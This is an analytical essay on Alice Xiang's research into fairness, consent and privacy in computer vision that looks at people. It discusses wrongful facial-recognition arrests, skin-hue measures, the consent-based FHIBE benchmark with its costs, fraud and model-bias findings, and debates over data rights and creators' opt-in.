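Photographs make the problem harder because a face can identify someone even after a developer has deleted the name. *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (Xiang, 2022) examines this problem in human-centric computer vision, which includes any software that finds, recognises or describes people in images. Xiang calls a person "seen" when a developer collects and processes their image to build such a system, and "mis-seen" when the finished system fails to detect them, confuses them with somebody else or describes them wrongly.

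She observes that many vision models make more mistakes with groups who rarely appear in their training images. For instance, algorithms developed in Western countries have done better on white faces, and those developed in East Asia have done better on East Asian faces. Developers can reduce these mistakes by collecting more pictures of the people their models get wrong. (More arrest records, by contrast, would not fix a bias in policing.) But developers then have to process more faces from groups that may already have good reason to fear surveillance, and label those faces by group.

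Developers could ask permission, but that is expensive. Image vendors quoted Xiang prices of up to $40 a picture. At $40 each, the more than one billion images Apple said it had used to develop Face ID would cost over $40 billion. IBM used a cheaper method in 2019, when it assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces from Flickr photographs to help researchers make fairer models. The photographs had permissive licences, but the people in them had not agreed to this use. IBM was soon sued under Illinois's biometric privacy law and withdrew the dataset. Other well-known datasets with Flickr pictures of people had been online for years without any lawsuits.

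Facial recognition can harm people even if their images are not in its training data. In 2019 police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, after software wrongly matched his face to a suspect's. His defence cost him almost $5,000, and he was in jail for ten days, before the case collapsed for lack of evidence. Police could have run the same search with a system trained on too few Black faces, and a false match would have been more likely.

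Better data could greatly reduce false matches, but even a rare error can lead to a wrongful arrest. Suppose police compare a suspect's photograph with the licence photographs of a million innocent men of the same race. If the system wrongly matches one man in 100,000, it will return ten innocent men. If more varied training images cut the error rate to one in a million, it will still return one, and an officer who arrests whoever comes up will have arrested an innocent man. Detroit's police agreed in 2024 not to arrest people based on a match alone, after Robert Williams sued them over another false match.

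Xiang points out that including someone's face in a training set harms their privacy less than it first appears. To identify a suspect, police need a reference set of faces linked to names or other information. An anonymous face in a training set helps a model learn about faces in general, but doesn't let police look that person up. The person does lose control, since their face may help build something they oppose. Illinois law treats collecting biometric data without consent as a violation in itself, whereas someone who is mis-seen usually has a legal claim only if another recognised harm follows. If facial recognition failed someone on the same day when they tried to unlock their phone, pay a bus fare and enter their office, they would probably have no claim, though Xiang admits that this is an extreme case.

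Xiang considers several remedies. Lawmakers could relax privacy rules for images used only in development, or for demographic data used only in bias audits, although she thinks such exceptions involve the worst trade-offs. The final version of the EU's AI Act, in 2024, included an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Developers could involve affected communities in designing the data collection. A trusted third party could collect images for everyone, but it would have to persuade people to take part. Microsoft tried something similar with a platform called Trove, which it closed in 2021 after gathering just over 60,000 images.

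Technical privacy protections have limits. A developer who blurs faces has to detect them first, and can't use the blurred images to train a face-recognition model. Blurred images can also still reveal sensitive information. *Privacy of Groups in Dense Street Imagery* (2025) describes a test on 25 million dashcam images from New York, in which researchers could easily infer pedestrians' membership of sensitive groups even though the images had been obscured. Synthetic faces avoid some privacy problems, but developers usually need real faces to generate them.

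Xiang's most original proposal is a right against being mis-seen. It would extend disparate-impact protection to all human-centric computer vision, including everyday products that existing anti-discrimination laws don't cover. Government auditors or private plaintiffs could enforce it. The proposal would give companies a reason to look for bias, but enforcing it would require knowing how a system performs for each group, which takes the data that companies lack. A modest test set, collected with consent, is a more realistic place to start than a billion training images, and Xiang's lab later built one, called FHIBE. Much of the accuracy evidence she cited in 2022 was from 2020 or earlier, and vision models have improved a lot since, but her team still found gaps between groups when it ran models on FHIBE in 2025.

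### Systems that perhaps should not exist

Critics object that some systems should not be built at all, however accurate they are. One version of this objection concerns people who never gave up any data. For example, someone who shares a picture of their tattoo to train a recognition model may help police identify strangers with similar tattoos. Xiang (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, replies that whether to ban a technology and whether to improve it are separate questions. Most people want their camera's autofocus to find their family's faces. She argues that if police are going to use facial recognition anyway, a less accurate system will lead to more wrongful arrests, especially of people who can't afford a good lawyer.

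She is right about autofocus, and probably about Parks. But she also writes that better accuracy would benefit everyone except those trying to evade law enforcement, and that is reassuring only where the laws are just. In her 2022 article, she mentions governments that use surveillance against journalists, opposition politicians and, in China, the Uyghurs. More accurate recognition would make those people worse off. The two questions are also not fully separate in practice, because poor accuracy for minorities has been one of the main arguments for restricting police use, and a developer who fixes it makes the system easier to sell. Xiang's reply works best for ordinary products and for police forces that courts can hold to account.

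### Describing people with fewer crude labels

Checking whether a dataset is diverse first requires deciding how to describe the people in it. For FairFace, a widely used dataset, crowd workers guessed each person's race, gender and age, and images on which they could not agree were discarded. Xiang pointed out in 2022 that this could remove people who don't fit neatly into the categories, such as those who are multiracial or non-binary.

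For skin colour, researchers had mostly used a scale from light to dark, often the six Fitzpatrick types, which dermatologists use to classify how skin reacts to sunlight. William Thong, Xiang and a colleague added a second dimension in *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023). Their first measure, L*, is perceived lightness. The second is the hue angle h*, which runs from red to yellow. With a* for the amount of red in a colour and b* for the amount of yellow:

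h* = arctan(b*/a*)

Two equally light faces can differ in hue. A face with a* = 15 and b* = 15 has a hue angle of 45°. One with a* = 10 and b* = 20 has an angle of about 63°, so it looks yellower. A test that only compares light with dark skin would treat them as the same.

The team found that common face datasets contained too many people with light, reddish skin and too few with dark, yellowish skin. Redder skin also made classifiers more likely to label a face as smiling. The measure is limited because it describes the colour of skin in a photograph, which changes with lighting and camera. Asking people to judge skin tone by eye also has problems, because their judgements are often biased. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) proposes a new scale for human raters to address this.

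In *A View From Somewhere* (2023), Jerone Andrews, Xiang and a colleague asked annotators which of three faces was the odd one out and collected 638,180 answers. They used these to train a model that places faces along continuous dimensions and estimates how much each dimension mattered to each annotator. The method avoids sorting faces into racial categories, but annotators' prejudices can still affect which faces they think look alike.

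### The mirror and its makers

In her essay "Mirror, Mirror," Xiang calls AI a mirror of both society and the people who build it. More representative data would make the reflection more accurate, but an accurate reflection of an unjust society would still show injustice, so somebody has to decide what a fairer one would look like.

If she is right, no measure of bias is entirely neutral, because someone chose to compare men with women, measure hue, or count an arrest as a crime. But some measures are still better than others. A researcher can check whether a dataset contains few people with yellowish skin, even though deciding that this matters is a value judgement.

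Xiang uses bail as an example. She argues that a model built only to predict re-arrest needs less correction, because reflecting biased policing helps it predict accurately. A court deciding whom to detain should care about crimes rather than arrests, so the developer has to separate the two. In the essay she says that disproportionate policing probably caused the higher re-arrest rates of Black defendants in the data behind COMPAS. That may be true of drug offences, but her study with Fogliato makes it harder to assume for violent ones, since police in those 16 states arrested a smaller share of Black offenders than of white ones. A developer who adjusted every arrest record for over-policing could make the figures for robbery and assault less accurate.

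## An image benchmark built on consent, and the case for data rights

After choosing which groups to compare, a developer still needs pictures of them. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes her poor options. Most public datasets were taken from the web without the subjects' consent, and some still circulate in copies after their makers withdrew them. The few datasets collected with consent were too limited for most vision tasks. Outsiders can't inspect a company's private dataset. The remaining option is not to check for bias. Xiang told AIhub that this was a catch-22, because developers had to rely on badly sourced data to make their models more ethical.

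Her lab's solution was FHIBE (pronounced "Feebee"), which Sony released in November 2025 with a paper in *Nature*. It consists of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Researchers and companies can download it for free and use it to test their models.

### Consent, pay and privacy

The design grew out of *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (2023), in which Sony AI researchers led by Jerone Andrews criticized scraped datasets for neglecting privacy and lacking the labels needed for fairness tests. Putting such recommendations into practice took about three years, though Xiang told AIhub that her team did not at first expect it to be a big deal.

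Sony hired vendors to recruit people, who sent in new or old photographs of themselves. Everyone pictured signed a consent form written to meet EU data protection law, and the copyright owner signed a separate agreement. Participants anywhere in the world can withdraw and keep their pay. Sony then deletes their pictures and, where possible, replaces them with similar ones. Copies that others have downloaded are harder to recall. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, also acknowledge that nobody can guarantee the participants' anonymity.

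Participants described themselves, so nobody had to guess their identity from their faces. The team asked for pronouns rather than gender identity or sex, since people more often make their pronouns public. It asked for ancestry rather than race because racial categories differ between countries. Paid annotators then outlined faces and bodies and marked as many as 33 points on each person, such as an eye or a foot.

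Bystanders had not signed consent forms, so the team used an image-generating model to paint over them, along with number plates and identity documents, and then checked every image by hand. Blurring faces would have left tattoos and other identifying marks visible. About a tenth of the images needed repainting. The team tested four kinds of vision model on the images before and after repainting and found no significant difference in performance.

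Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median image subject received 12 times the applicable minimum, whereas people in scraped datasets receive nothing. The cash amounts may still have been small, since 71.5% of the images came from lower-middle-income countries, where minimum wages can be very low.

Sony's terms forbid using FHIBE to train models, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. They also ban using it to train race or gender classifiers, although its detailed labels would be useful for that.

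According to Hutiri and Hoag, Sony excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington State, mainland China and countries under US sanctions from taking part. Illinois, Texas and Washington have biometric privacy laws, so the reason was probably legal caution. If so, that is odd, because the Illinois law is largely about getting consent, and FHIBE was supposed to show how to get it. Participants also had to pass a short English test, which made them more likely to understand what they were signing but excluded much of the world.

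### Comparison with earlier datasets

Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 datasets that researchers had used for fairness tests. Most consisted of scraped images or drew on scraped collections, and the makers of seven had withdrawn them. Only four datasets came with any mention of consent, and the makers of one, Dollar Street, had not named AI development as a purpose when they asked for consent.

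| Dataset | Consent | Images or videos | From Africa | Visual variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | Yes | 10,318 | 44.7% | 70 |
| Casual Conversations v1 | Yes | 45,186 | 0% | 29 |
| Casual Conversations v2 | Yes | 26,467 | 0% | 42 |
| FACET | No | 31,702 | 2.8% | 94 |
| MIAP | No | 13,762 | 1.7% | 151 |

The last column gives the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of completely different images that would provide the same variety. A set of identical pictures scores 1. FHIBE is more varied than the two Casual Conversations datasets, in which people mostly face the camera indoors, but less varied than the datasets made without consent. FHIBE's subjects tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, which probably helps explain why models did better on it than on scraped test sets in many tasks. A good score on FHIBE therefore does not guarantee good performance on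 a crowded street.

The team had aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too few older people and too few people with light skin. Only 4.4% of the images came from Europe. FHIBE covers 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry subregion and skin tone, but the median combination has nine images, so many comparisons at this level of detail would rest on very little data.

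### Where the models failed

The team ran existing models on eight specialised tasks, such as detecting people or restoring blurry faces. For most of these tasks, it measured the gap between the groups with the best and worst results as:

D = 1 − (median score of the worst group) / (median score of the best group)

With medians of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, D is 0.25. The largest gaps appeared between groups defined by several traits at once, such as pronouns, age and ancestry. This is partly because dividing the same people into more and smaller groups tends to widen the gap between the two most extreme groups. The team excluded groups with fewer than ten subjects and differences that were not statistically significant, which removes many chance results, but the remaining gaps may still be exaggerated.

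The more convincing results come from using the labels to find out why a model failed. The team tested three face-verification models, which check whether two photographs show the same person. All three were less accurate for people with she/her pronouns, and the team traced this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. A developer could therefore improve how the model handles changes in hairstyle without collecting more women's faces. That would ease the conflict Xiang had described between being seen and being mis-seen.

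Models that only detect faces did better on people with she/her pronouns. For one of them, RetinaFace, this was partly because men with no visible hair were often bald, which made their faces harder to find, while women with no visible hair were usually wearing close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear. Models that label the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because they handled grey and white facial hair badly.

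Person detectors did better on darker-skinned people in FHIBE but on lighter-skinned people in FACET. The team found that the performance of one detector, Faster R-CNN, depended on how many body points were visible. Among images with many visible points, the team found no significant difference by skin tone, so most of the gap probably came from images in which part of the body was hidden. This does not prove that the detector works equally well for all skin tones, because a real difference is harder to detect in a smaller sample. But someone who looked at only one of the two datasets could easily have mistaken an effect of pose for an effect of skin colour.

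The team also tested two general-purpose models. One of them, CLIP, matches images with descriptions. Given a choice of gender-related descriptions, it picked a neutral one with a probability of 0.69 for people with he/him pronouns and 0.38 for those with she/her pronouns. The team interprets this as CLIP treating men as the default kind of person. CLIP also often misgendered men with long hair.

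CLIP also disproportionately associated people of African ancestry with outdoor scenes. To check whether the people in the images caused this, the team blacked them out. CLIP then became better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones. Because the rest of each picture stayed the same, this is good evidence that the presence of a person had been pushing CLIP towards "outdoors", most strongly for people of African ancestry.

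BLIP-2 answers questions about images. Asked why someone was likeable, it often gave answers such as "because she is a woman". Its answers about people's jobs included "teacher", "prostitute" and "drug dealer". Asked what crime a person had committed, which no ordinary photograph can show, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry and for people with darker skin. The team had selected the prompts that drew the most answers and identified toxic ones with a list of keywords, so the results can be used to compare groups but not to estimate how often an ordinary user would have seen toxic answers.

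CLIP dates from 2021 and BLIP-2 from 2023, so we can learn little from these results about the models people use now. The benchmark will remain useful if developers run it on newer models. In *An Industry Benchmark for Data Fairness* (2026), an MIT Sloan Management Review podcast episode, Xiang said that more than 60 institutions had downloaded FHIBE within a couple of weeks. The downloads suggest interest, though some of those institutions may never have tested a model with it.

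### The price of consent

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and spent about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to about $74 for each image it released, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and project managers who worked on FHIBE at least part-time.

Sony spent much of the money on pictures it could not use. The team rejected 6,868 images because they were of poor quality or did not meet the specifications. It rejected another 5,855, a fifth of everything it had bought, because of problems with consent or copyright forms. It then removed 3,848 more because it suspected the people who submitted them were not the people pictured.

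Good pay may have encouraged some of this fraud. Vendors offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit pictures of them. Accepting old photographs made the pictures more natural but cheating harder to detect. The suspicious images disproportionately showed older and lighter-skinned people, so removing them left the dataset less balanced. Zhao, Scheuerman, Xiang and others had already interviewed dataset curators for a 2024 study and catalogued difficulties at every stage of building a fair dataset, from planning to maintenance.

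Some fraud probably remains in the dataset. After the main exclusions left 2,017 people, a specialist searched by hand for 400 of them and found pictures of 14 online. The team removed those 14. If the same rate of 3.5% held for the other 1,617, a similar search would find pictures of about 57 more. Some of them will have submitted pictures that they had also posted themselves. But in other cases a stranger may have signed the consent form, which is a serious flaw in a dataset whose main attraction is consent. The authors deserve credit for publishing the result of the manual search.

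### Whether the method could supply training data

FHIBE is tiny compared with the datasets that companies use for training. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images. FHIBE cost about $30 per released image, excluding fixed costs, and at that rate 400 million images would cost about $12 billion. The comparison is a little unfair, since training images don't need 33 body points labeled. Xiang and colleagues mention GeoDE, a dataset without human subjects that cost $1.08 per image. At that price, 400 million images would cost about $430 million, which the largest AI companies could afford. Pictures of people would cost more because of consent forms and fraud checks, and vendors might not find enough willing people at any price.

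Xiang replied in her AIhub interview that FHIBE is a proof of concept that others can now copy and scale up more easily. She also hopes that researchers will learn to train good models on smaller datasets, so that what models need and what companies can collect ethically "meet in the middle". The first part is reasonable, since another company could borrow the consent process and fraud checks and would know what to budget for. The second part is only a hope. Her team trained no models on FHIBE, so it has no evidence of how good a model trained only on consensual data would be. The objection hardly matters for testing, because a few thousand well-labelled images are enough to reveal a large gap between groups.

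Xiang told AI Magazine that companies keep scraping because it is "inexpensive and familiar", and that ethical data would justify its cost by increasing trust, lowering legal risk and improving models. Her argument is unlikely to persuade a company unless it expects to be sued for scraping.

### "Data nihilism" and regulation

In May 2026 Xiang took her case to the general public in *TIME*. *Are We Entering the Age of Data Nihilism?* (2026) defines data nihilism as a growing belief that our data has lost its value because we have lost control over it. AI developers, meanwhile, value it very highly. Xiang rejects the choice between protecting data rights and keeping up in the AI race, and cites her team's work as evidence that companies can obtain data with consent and fair pay. Her team has shown this for a test set, FHIBE, which does not establish her broader claim that it is possible for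 "cutting-edge AI".

Her evidence for nihilism is a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 81% of Americans were concerned about how companies use their data and 73% felt they had little or no control over it. These figures are good evidence of resignation, but people who thought their data worthless would presumably worry less about it.

She also calls the flow of value from internet users to AI companies one of the greatest wealth transfers in modern history, but she does not estimate its size. Payment might not change much for most people. If AI companies set aside $10 billion a year and divided it among a billion people, each would get $10. The right to refuse could matter more to them than the money. The argument for pay is stronger for professional musicians or illustrators, who may have to compete with a model trained on their own work.

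Xiang accuses regulators in the United States, Japan and India of tacitly endorsing the disregard for data rights, since they are willing to weaken data protection to speed up AI development. She wants regulators and researchers to focus on consent and compensation, including opt-in or opt-out schemes that give people meaningful control. She had sounded more optimistic in her 2024 interview with Sony AI, saying that ethics was becoming a requirement rather than an optional extra, although companies now had to reconcile the rules of different jurisdictions. These views are compatible, because a government can require more safety checks on AI while making it easier to collect the data.

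The largest danger she describes in the essay is economic, because a few companies could end up with most of the benefits of AI. In the MIT Sloan Management Review podcast, she discussed the risks of using biased systems in everyday and high-stakes settings. Sony AI's *Advancing AI Highlights from February 2026* (2026) announced her keynote on how responsible AI is evolving as autonomous agents emerge.

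Data rights would not prevent every harm. In their 2024 taxonomy of harms from speech generators, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang distinguished people who are the subject of synthetic speech from those who interact with it, suffer from its use or cannot use it. One of their examples is swatting, in which anonymous callers use synthetic voices to send police to a school or an innocent person's home. A consent rule could protect the person whose voice a system copies, but it would not protect a family targeted by swatting, because that family never supplied any data.

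### Creators' rights and Sony's interest

Xiang's team now focuses on responsible AI for the creative industries and on protecting creators' rights, according to AI Magazine. Elsewhere in the company, Sony AI researchers have proposed a "nuanced opt-in", under which developers could use a work only if its creator had explicitly allowed it. Under an opt-out system, creators have to find out that their work is being used and then object.

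Paying creators according to their influence on a model's output would also require measuring that influence. Sony AI's *Protecting Creator's Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) describes an attempt by some of Xiang's colleagues. They trained a music generator on 115,000 tracks, then used techniques meant to undo a model's training on chosen examples. They estimated from the changes in its behaviour which tracks had most influenced a generated song. In another study, colleagues tested watermarks, which are inaudible signals that identify a recording. None survived one of the newer compression methods based on neural networks.

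About half of Sony's business is in content creation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Rip Off Creatives If Generative AI Can Play Fair?*. Sony would therefore probably gain from a strict opt-in rule, which would force AI companies to negotiate for licences. Sony is also a heavy user of AI. Wccftech's *Sony Becomes Biggest Publisher to Openly Embrace AI in Game Development* (2026) reports that Sony Pictures alone has invested more than $50 million in it. Under an opt-in rule, Sony could collect licence fees from other AI developers while training models on works it already owns.

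Many independent artists also want an opt-in rule, so Sony's interest in one is no reason to reject it. But if a rule for music required only the copyright owner's permission, a record label that owns a singer's recordings could license her voice against her wishes. For FHIBE, Sony required consent from the person in the picture as well as permission from the copyright owner.
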